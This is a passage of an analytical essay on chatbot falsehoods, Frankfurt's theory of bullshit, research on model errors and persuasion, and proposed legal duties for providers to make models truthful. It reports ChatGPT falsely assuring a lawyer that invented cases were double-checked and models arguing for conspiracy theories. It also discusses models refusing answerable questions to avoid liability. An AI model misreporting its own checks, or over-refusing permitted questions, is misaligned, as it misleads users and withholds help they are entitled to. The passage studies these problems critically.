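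Some courts have added rules about AI or citations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change in one US state that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. The number of cases has fallen this year, but Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. Citations improved a great deal after GPT-3.5 but then got worse, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations. If each citation carried that risk independently, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing a fake, though later models may well do better.

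A comparison between courts could separate the effect of rules from that of better software, which the national totals can't do. Vaquill notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI and decided against it. If fabricated citations fell faster in similar courts that adopted such a requirement, the rule would be a plausible cause, provided that AI use and judges' vigilance had changed at about the same rate there as in the Fifth Circuit.

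Checking citations will probably do more good than requiring disclosure. A statement that a lawyer used AI, like the general notice under a chatbot's answers, doesn't show which citation to doubt, whereas a check can identify the false one. The lookup tool that Hicks describes compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find, so a court could run it on every brief it receives. Some judges have also tried to add a human check. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to point out fake citations in their opponents' filings.

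An automatic lookup would have caught the invented case *Varghese* on the day LoDuca filed it, but it would not catch a lawyer misdescribing a real case. If courts adopt such tools widely, the number of invented cases could fall towards zero while misdescribed ones continue as before, because finding those still requires someone to read them.

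## Is indifference to truth a greater threat to knowledge than lying?

A single false citation does about the same harm whether its source was lying or didn't care. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* would have lost just as much time if the lawyers had made up the cases themselves instead of getting them from ChatGPT. But Frankfurt called bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies because of how he thought the habit affects people.

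Most people treat a statement's falsity as some reason not to make it, even if they often override that reason. Augustine's pure liar treats it as a reason to make the statement, and the bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. Honest people and liars therefore both keep consulting their beliefs about how things are, so lying doesn't make anyone less fit to tell the truth. But someone who considers only what it suits him to say gets out of the habit of consulting those beliefs, and Frankfurt feared that he could lose the habit altogether.

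Frankfurt's prediction is about individual speakers. Olsson (2008), in *Knowledge, Truth, and Bullshit*, recalls that Frankfurt later extended it to society, describing bullshitting as a more insidious threat to civilized life than lying. The extension needs a further assumption, because a speaker who loses the habit of attending to the truth harms others only if they rely on him or start to imitate him.

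The prediction doesn't fit language models especially well. In the Marketplace experiment, RLHF made a model's claims depend much less on the facts, but its internal beliefs were less affected. Chatbots are more likely to weaken their users' attention to truth than their own.

### Liars choose their falsehoods

*Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) finds the prediction far-fetched even for people. Its example is Edwina, an invented advertising executive who helps make a commercial for a weight-loss pill without wondering whether the pill works. She may still be an expert on German Romantic poetry, and she has to know a lot about what her audience will believe. Her indifference is limited to the pill, but Frankfurt's argument requires it to spread to everything else she thinks about.

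In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), Cassam disputes the claim that indifference to truth is a greater threat than lying. Hitler and Goebbels used colossal lies to promote policies that killed millions, and most bullshitters look harmless by comparison. A liar can choose the most damaging falsehood and keep repeating it, while someone who doesn't care what is true has no particular reason to choose that one.

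This is a strong objection to the claim that bullshit is always worse. But it compares ordinary bullshitters with the worst liars in history, and it assumes that those liars weren't also bullshitters. By the test that Stokke and Fallis propose, a propagandist is both a liar and a bullshitter if he would have spread the same story for the same reasons even if he had believed it. They also discuss a more radical view, on which nearly all ordinary liars are indifferent to truth, since they lie to get money or avoid a dinner and not for the sake of falsehood. If that is right, we can't rank lying against indifference, because most lies would be examples of indifference.

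Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, compares how much credibility speakers keep after they are caught lying or bullshitting. We can still trust a bullshitter not to say what he believes is false, but we can't trust a liar's statements at all. Webber concludes that, other things being equal, society should condemn lying more strongly than bullshit. He allows that other things often aren't equal, since bullshit medical advice is worse than a lie that protects a surprise party.

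Webber's argument relies on being able to challenge the bullshitter. He suggests asking whether the bullshitter *believes* the statement, because a bullshitter asked whether it is true can answer with more bullshit. One who says he believes it becomes a liar, which he has good reason to avoid. This works only on speakers who care about their reputation. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked them. A chatbot that answers such challenges with more plausible text has none of the credibility that Webber grants to human bullshitters.

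Some experiments suggest that people dismiss bullshitters less readily than liars. Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2022), in *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies*, found that a persuasive message had more influence, both immediately and after a delay, when they labelled its source a bullshitter than when they labelled it dishonest. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes a related study from 2023, in which people read an advertisement for a fictitious gluten-free pizza. Two weeks later, those told that the advertiser was a known bullshitter liked the pizza more than those told he was a known liar.

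These results support Frankfurt's worry that people are too relaxed about bullshit, but only if the extra trust is a mistake. If Webber is right, a known bullshitter deserves a little more trust than a known liar. Also, the pizza study measured how much people liked a product, not whether they believed something false about it.

### Getting to Larissa

Indifferent speech also has the advantage over lies that it is often true. Olsson takes up Plato's example of a traveller who asks a guide the way to Larissa. The guide is unreliable but happens to point the right way, and the traveller is better off for having asked.

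Olsson thinks reliable sources are still worth more, because they tend to produce further true beliefs. This depends on four conditions. The traveller must face similar questions again, still have access to the same source, return to it because it worked last time, and find it reliable on the new question too. Chatbots easily meet the first three. They often fail the fourth, because a model that is right about capitals may make up dissertation titles. Correct answers to earlier questions then lead the user to trust the chatbot on questions where it is unreliable.

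Olsson also sets out a puzzle for Frankfurt, who believed that a society needs many shared truths to prosper, that bullshit prevents people from sharing them, and that our society is full of bullshit. Yet it prospers. One possible explanation is that bullshit is unevenly spread, and that science, for instance, has ways of limiting it. Another comes from computer simulations by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, in which people estimate some quantity and repeatedly revise their estimates:

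new opinion = α × truth + (1 − α) × average of the opinions near one's own

α is the strength of a person's own pull towards the truth. Someone indifferent to the truth has an α of zero and just averages the opinions close to hers. In one simulation, half the population had a slight pull towards the truth and the other half had none, yet everyone ended up fairly close to it. The indifferent half got there by listening to the rest. But when the truth was an extreme position, some of the indifferent people formed a separate group far from it.

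The indifferent people in this model keep adjusting to their neighbours, which a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer to everyone does not do. Suppose everyone has a pull of 0.1 and takes all the other opinions seriously, but gives a tenth of the averaging to a chatbot with a fixed, wrong estimate. Opinions then settle where

opinion = 0.1 × truth + 0.81 × opinion + 0.09 × chatbot's estimate

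which is 9/19, or about 47 per cent, of the way from the truth to the chatbot's error. Real people don't average numbers like this, but the example shows why a society that copes well with many scattered bullshitters might cope less well with one that everybody consults.

### Harm, volume and detection

Whether indifference to truth is a greater threat than lying depends partly on what we count. Per false statement, lies are probably worse, because liars can choose whom to mislead. A chatbot that gets a voting deadline wrong may mislead supporters of any party, whereas a liar would send the wrong date to the opposing party's supporters.

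Indifferent speech makes up for this in volume. Frankfurt points out that a liar inserts one falsehood at one place in a set of beliefs, while a bullshitter produces as much as the situation requires. A chatbot that answers a million questions and gets 2 per cent wrong gives 20,000 wrong answers, which is more lies than most liars could tell. It also gives 980,000 right answers, and whether people are better off overall depends on which questions it gets wrong and where they would otherwise have looked.

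It is less clear which kind of error is easier to notice. A good liar fits his falsehood to the surrounding facts, but the invented *Varghese* decision was inconsistent about who had died. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are mainly concerned with much subtler errors, which they call careless speech. These are small inaccuracies and one-sided summaries that only an expert would detect. Reitsma adds that people who mislead by insinuation can always protest that they never said the false thing, so exposing them takes an extra step. That applies to a chatbot that recommends a vacuum cleaner without mentioning its missing filter, but not to one that cites an invented case.

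### Three sources that are really one

People often protect themselves against error by consulting several sources. Suppose three sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If all three copy their answers from one model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 90 per cent of the time.

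Copying also makes agreement less informative. When three independent sources agree, they are almost certainly right, because the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. Three copies of the same source agree whether or not that source is right.

| Questions on which the three copy one model | Majority is right | Answer is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.9% |
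| Half | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| All | 90.0% | 90.0% |

A reader who doesn't know about the copying will be 99.9 per cent certain when she should be only 90 per cent certain. Each source is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Separate models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models chose wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. Some of the agreement may be due to particularly tempting wrong options, which would mislead people as well. Even so, asking a second chatbot is clearly a weaker check on the first than it seems.

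Lying can cause the same problem. A propaganda office with a thousand fake accounts is also one source pretending to be many, though three liars with different interests may well contradict one another. The threat depends on how many people rely on the same source, and far more people rely on a popular chatbot than on most liars.

A repeated error can also help someone who does intend harm. Wachter and colleagues describe how models that write software sometimes invent the same non-existent code package repeatedly. Attackers can upload a malicious package under that name and wait for programmers to install it. The attack works because the error is predictable, even though the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

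### Do small errors add up?

Wachter and colleagues argue that careless speech does its main damage slowly. Models favour what appears most often in their training text, so they repeat majority accounts of history and science and leave out minority ones. People publish the results, later models train on them, and the errors and uniformity grow. Safety training could make this worse if models refuse to discuss genocide or violence against minorities. Rudko and Bashirpour Bonab (2025) make a related argument in *ChatGPT is incredible (at being average)*. Likely answers are usually ordinary, so a society that relies on them risks losing unusual ones, even if the likely answers contain nothing false.

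Accumulating errors and growing uniformity are different problems. An encyclopedia can make knowledge more uniform by correcting local myths, which is mostly a gain. Uniformity does harm when the shared answer is wrong or hides a real disagreement.

In the best example from Wachter and colleagues, an American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of the Scots Wikipedia by replacing English words one at a time from a dictionary. Few people read it, so few noticed. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote something like English in a comic accent. This fits their account of how errors pass from trusted sources into models, though one example can't show how common that is, or that ChatGPT got its Scots from those pages.

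The evidence for the rest is thin. Wachter and colleagues cite research in which image models deteriorated when trained on their own output, and expected the same of text. Shumailov and colleagues reported this in a small language model in 2024, but their result doesn't show any effect on what people know. On uniformity, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found that writers who received story ideas from AI produced stories more similar to one another's. The study tested only short stories, so it doesn't show that factual beliefs become more uniform. Wachter and colleagues say that the communal harms can't yet be fully accounted for.

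Nobody seems to have shown that language models have made the public know less or hold more uniform beliefs. Nor does anyone seem to have shown a long-term effect on people's habits of checking, which is closest to Frankfurt's original worry. Researchers could test for the first two effects by giving the same people a factual quiz every year and recording where they get their information. If heavy chatbot users increasingly gave the same wrong answers as chatbots, while other people's errors stayed varied, that would be good evidence that errors were accumulating and beliefs were becoming more uniform.

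### Wrong answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The 45 per cent figure therefore greatly overstates how often the assistants gave false news, and all four have changed since.

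These errors matter because people who act on outdated news can come to harm even if nobody meant to mislead them. But the study didn't compare the assistants with the sources people would otherwise have used. With major inaccuracies in one answer out of five, the assistants are less reliable than a broadcaster's own website but might be more reliable than a neighbour's recollection.

### Persuasion for and against the truth

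Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

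That benefit is larger and longer-lasting than most people would expect from a bullshit machine, but the researchers had told the model which side to take. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the model argue both for and against theories that participants were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did much the same. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

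Deliberate propaganda gives a similar result. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans either articles from real covert campaigns or versions written by GPT-3. About 24 per cent of people who read neither version agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Even an old model could therefore write propaganda nearly as persuasive as the original. The researchers gave participants the articles, so the results don't measure how much harm such campaigns do when they have to find an audience.

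In these experiments, the harm came from a person who wanted others to believe something false and a model that would argue for it. Ranking lying against indifference misses this combination, in which a liar can use a model to produce many arguments for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. Its success had depended heavily on false claims, so a model that made only true ones would be far less useful to a liar.

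## Should the law require providers to make models truthful?

Someone who uses a model to spread a lie may be liable under existing fraud or defamation laws. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a false answer that nobody intended. Wachter and colleagues call such answers careless speech. They argue that a model's provider, the company that develops it or offers it to the public, should have a legal duty to reduce them.

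### What makes speech careless

Careless speech, as they define it, is text that a model produces in response to a factual prompt and that an average user would reasonably take as true. The prompt doesn't have to ask for a fact outright. "What is the best way to cook a steak?" counts, because a useful answer refers to real cooking techniques. The text must also have at least one of these defects:

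- false or invented claims
- reliance on one viewpoint where there are several established ones
- missing context that the reader needs
- no sign of uncertainty where the model has little to go on
- no references
- references that the model put together without consulting any source
- inaccurate summaries of the sources it cites

Wachter and colleagues are mainly concerned with subtle errors, but some of their examples are glaring. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He had never been indicted, but Bing invented a scandal and linked to a newspaper article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. Other examples are subtler. ChatGPT, for instance, listed explicit consent as a necessary basis for processing personal data under European law, when it is only one of several possible bases.

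In EU policy, disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people or to gain from it, while misinformation is such content shared without harmful intent. Careless speech differs from disinformation because the provider doesn't want to mislead anyone. It is harder to distinguish from misinformation. Wachter and colleagues separate the two by how false the content is and how quickly it does harm. A careless answer can be true in every sentence and still leave out something important. The researchers expect its harm to build up slowly, though there is little evidence for this.

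None of the defects on the list depends on how careful the provider was. A chatbot that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital without citing a source has one of them, even if its provider was careful. Elsewhere, the paper describes a careless speaker as one who has not taken sufficient precautions. A charge of carelessness is fair only if the answer was flawed and the provider could reasonably have done more to prevent it.

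Carelessness in this sense is a failure to meet a standard, whereas indifference is a lack of concern. A surgeon who cares about her patients is still negligent if she forgets to count the swabs, while one who cares only about his fees may count them every time because he is afraid of being sued. We can judge negligence without knowing how the surgeon feels. Similarly, we can ask whether a provider tested its model and fixed the errors it found without deciding whether the model has a mind. Wachter and colleagues explicitly avoid attributing care or intent to models. They also think "bullshit" doesn't fully describe current models, because providers train them towards truth, along with other goals.

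### What European law already requires

Wachter and colleagues looked for duties to tell the truth in EU law and found many small ones but no general one.

| Area of law | Existing duty | Why it mostly misses chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Free expression | People may have to prove damaging claims about others | The law protects incorrect statements that infringe nobody's rights |
| Journalism | Journalists must give accurate information | Providers would first have to count as journalists |
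| Advertising | Advertisers must describe products accurately | The duty falls on the advertiser who uses the model |
| Archives and libraries | National laws require accurate records | Providers don't run archives, though people use chatbots in similar ways |
| Science | Researchers must report honestly | The duty may cover a company's researchers but not its products |
| Education | Teaching must be objective and pluralistic | The duty covers schools and perhaps specialised teaching chatbots |
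| AI Act | Providers must document their models and test the most powerful ones | Nothing requires the output to be true |
| Digital Services Act | Large platforms and search engines must limit misinformation | The duty reaches a model only when such a service hosts it |

Much of this law is based on human rights, which mainly bind governments rather than companies. The European Court of Human Rights has also declined to arbitrate historical truth, and sees its role as letting competing views be heard.

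Other duties apply to particular professions. Wachter and colleagues think these are easiest to extend to specialised products, such as a chatbot that assesses patients, which does much the same job as a medical practitioner. A general chatbot does work from many fields. They suggest that this could itself justify a general duty to be truthful, because people in so many of those fields already have one.

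The Digital Services Act protects companies from liability for hosting other people's content, and in return they must act when they learn that something is illegal. A chatbot's provider creates the content, so it probably gets neither the protection nor the obligations, which is an odd gap in the law.

The most promising precedent is a German case, brought in 2011 by the chairman of a food supplement company. He sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name, although neither had any basis in fact. He lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2013. The court knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches. It still held that users expect them to have some real connection with the name, and that Google was responsible because its own program had produced them.

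Wachter and colleagues think this reasoning could apply to chatbots, but they recognise its limits. Google had to act only after someone told it about the problem, and the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. An answer that misstates the law on personal data damages nobody's reputation, and the people it misleads rarely know enough to complain.

### The proposed duty

Wachter and colleagues want legislators to create a duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to providers of general and specialised models, and to companies that build commercial products on them. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence and draw on varied sources, instead of favouring whatever the training text repeats most often. They would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this, and consult local people on contentious topics.

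Wachter and colleagues want this consultation because they don't think any company or government should be the sole judge of truth. They follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in focusing on how people investigate and justify claims, with everyone free to object. Providers already make many of these decisions in private when they choose what to train a model to say. Wachter and colleagues welcome the experiments in public input that OpenAI has funded, but they want the public involved in the retraining itself. In a summary from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter calls the goal "public governance of truth in LLMs".

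The proposal doesn't settle how much care is enough. Taken literally, a duty to minimise careless speech never ends, since a provider could always hire another fact-checker. Negligence law usually requires only reasonable precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, on which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a €1 million check would remove a 10 per cent chance that a chatbot's dosage advice causes €50 million of injuries. The expected loss is €5 million, so skipping the check is negligent. For a slightly one-sided summary of a war, nobody knows what number to use for L.

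### Negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a narrower standard in *Truthful AI*, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI systems of the time could understand, and how much certainty the subject requires, but not on why the system made the statement.

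A model that repeats a misprint from a reliable catalogue would meet this standard, but one that invents a dissertation title would not, provided that current systems can recognise such guesses. The standard would rise as systems improved, so an error that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent now.

Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, so that a system could assert only what it believed. They warned that it is hard to establish what a system believes, and that a developer could satisfy the rule by training a system to believe convenient falsehoods.

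They also define an AI "lie" as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth. This definition, which doesn't mention belief or intention, is closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to ordinary lying. A shopping assistant that says whatever pleases customers could lie in this sense without having any view about the product.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than people. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which may be impossible to show in a machine. One system can mislead millions of people. A system is also easier to check than a person, because its owner can record everything it writes. Recording everything a person says would be intolerable. They propose that certifiers test systems before release and that adjudicators rule on disputed statements afterwards. Certification could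 be voluntary or compulsory.

This standard covers only falsehoods. The shopping assistant that didn't mention that the vacuum cleaner's filter was unspecified would meet it, although the missing context makes its answer careless speech. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could ask a truthful system a follow-up question, such as "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" That could work well, but only for customers who already suspect something is missing.

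### Reckless disregard

American defamation law has a test that sounds like Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue over a false statement have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or acted with reckless disregard for whether it was true. The courts later extended this requirement to other public figures. Private individuals can usually win by proving negligence.

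The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a speaker is reckless only if he had serious doubts about the truth of his statement. A pure bullshitter who never wonders whether his story is true has no doubts, so he might escape liability. The test is also hard to apply to chatbots. A provider knows that some of its chatbot's answers are false, but it usually has no opinion about a particular sentence until someone complains about it, because none of its employees has read it.

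The table compares the three tests. Its last column sets aside whether the answer could damage anyone's reputation.

| Answer | Has a defect of careless speech? | Negligent falsehood? | Reckless disregard by the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misprint from a reliable catalogue | Yes | No | No |
| Invents a dissertation title | Yes | Yes, if current systems can recognise such guesses | Probably not |
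| Praises a product but omits a crucial gap in the information | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Repeats a false accusation after a complaint | Yes | Probably | Possibly |

### Who would decide what is true?

People disagree about what is true on many questions. Evans and colleagues point out that some strict standards would stop a system from taking a confident position on whether God exists. They aim only to prevent egregious falsehoods, and suggest that systems could meet standards of varying strictness, with the strictest suited to systems that mostly avoid controversy. Wachter and colleagues argue that the duty they propose doesn't impose a single body of truth, because it requires a variety of sources.

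Presenting several viewpoints can conflict with accuracy. An answer on whether homeopathy cures cancer shouldn't give both sides equal space. Wachter and colleagues ask for several viewpoints mainly where there is a well-established debate, but somebody has to decide which debates qualify. Public consultation doesn't fully solve this, because a consultation that only counted votes would turn truth into a matter of majority opinion, which is what Wachter and colleagues criticise models for doing. It would have to weigh people's evidence, which is closer to what Habermas had in mind.

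A related fear is that governments would use the duty to censor. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture whoever judges the statements. They imagine a public health agency that wanted to use AI in mid-2020 to tell people that COVID-19 is airborne. An adjudicator who relied on official guidance might well have ruled against the agency's statement, which turned out to be right. Their safeguards include letting systems propose unconventional theories, as long as they present them as unconventional, and letting adjudicators depart from earlier rulings.

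These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. But a few companies already decide how models answer disputed questions, so doing nothing isn't neutral. The best protection may be to limit the duty to what outsiders can check without settling disputes, such as whether a cited article exists or how often a model's confident answers are wrong.

### Free speech

European law seems to allow a duty to make models truthful. It protects incorrect statements, but it also lets governments restrict businesses in the public interest. Wachter and colleagues mention a ruling that upheld limits on marketing alcohol as "easily digestible". They admit that preventing careless speech doesn't fit easily among the interests that courts have accepted so far, such as public health.

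The prospects for such a law are weaker in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, so a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat it as speech at an early stage of the case. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause.

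Evans and colleagues answer that a standard for AI leaves people free to say whatever they like. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a company might argue that its chatbot expresses the company's own views, and users might claim a right to hear what the chatbot says. A rule requiring providers to publish error rates would probably be easier to defend than one punishing particular statements, although American law also limits what governments can force companies to publish.

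### Models that decline to answer

If a company is liable for false answers but not for refusals, it has a reason to make its model refuse. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 medical questions correctly. Its provider could avoid liability for the other ten by blocking all medical questions, but users would then lose the 90 correct answers too.

Evans and colleagues partly welcome refusals. Their standard would almost never force a system to reveal anything, which protects privacy. An assistant that always declines to discuss its owner's health reveals nothing by declining. But they add that developers must aim to make systems informative. Wachter and colleagues worry more about refusals, such as refusals to discuss genocide. Their definition of careless speech doesn't clearly cover refusals, since a flat refusal makes no factual claim. A workable duty would require measuring how often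 a model declines questions it could have answered, as well as how often it is wrong.

### The law in December 2026

Courts have held businesses responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This finding of carelessness didn't depend on any theory of the chatbot's mind. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost of such invented answers.

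The developers of general chatbots have faced mostly defamation claims. OpenAI won what was apparently the first such case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and its summary falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the Georgia court held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken this as fact, partly because ChatGPT repeatedly warned that it can be inaccurate. The court also found no actual malice, and Walters admitted that he suffered no damage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

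The German court in the autocomplete case gave less weight to what users know about the technology. It thought people may believe a suggestion even if they understand where it comes from. The experiments on persuasion support the court's view, since false answers often convinced people who had read a warning. If warnings protect a provider from liability, the provider has less reason to make its answers more accurate.

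Such suits have continued since Walters lost. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to stop a case brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory of actual malice, which involves statements against Google allegedly made by its own chatbot. A court should be wary of such evidence, because a chatbot that makes false statements about Starbuck could also make false statements about Google's motives.

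James Keene's suit against Google is a better test of what a provider must do after a complaint. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that the AI summaries above Google's search results falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and that false claims continued long after he told the company. A judge let part of the case proceed in September. If Keene proves his allegations, Google will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to doubt the statements. According to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), a German court has already held Google liable for false claims in these summaries, and Google is contesting the ruling.

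Other claims involve physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

European data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not an error damages anyone's reputation. The privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator in 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. In 2025 it complained in Norway that ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of his own children. The law doesn't cover false statements that involve no personal data, such as a description of an invented battle.

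The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was at fault. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money they lose. It is unclear how far the directive covers bad advice, because its preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product.

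A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. One of them compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act is enough, although amendments had recently weakened that law and delayed a core part of it. The Council gave them final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

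### Harm that no one can sue over

The charger comparison fits a wrong drug dose better than a subtly one-sided history lesson. Every court case here depends on an identifiable person who lost, or claims to have lost, money, health or reputation. Data-protection law and the new product rules also protect identifiable people. Wachter and colleagues expected even the withdrawn directive to help little against careless speech. Claimants would have had to prove that the provider was at fault, and a provider with no duty to be truthful is not at fault merely because its model is untruthful.

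The AI Act comes closest to covering diffuse harm, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risks", which can include risks to society as a whole. But the code of practice for these providers, published in 2025, singles out four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only the last concerns what people believe, and a slightly wrong answer not designed to influence anyone doesn't fit that category well.

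Wachter and colleagues compare careless speech to environmental damage, which also spreads across many people without giving any one of them a strong legal case. Governments limit and measure emissions rather than relying on the people harmed to sue. A regulator could similarly sample a chatbot's answers on different subjects and set a maximum error rate for each subject, along with a limit on needless refusals. Choosing those limits would require some idea of how much harm the errors do, which nobody has yet measured for general knowledge.
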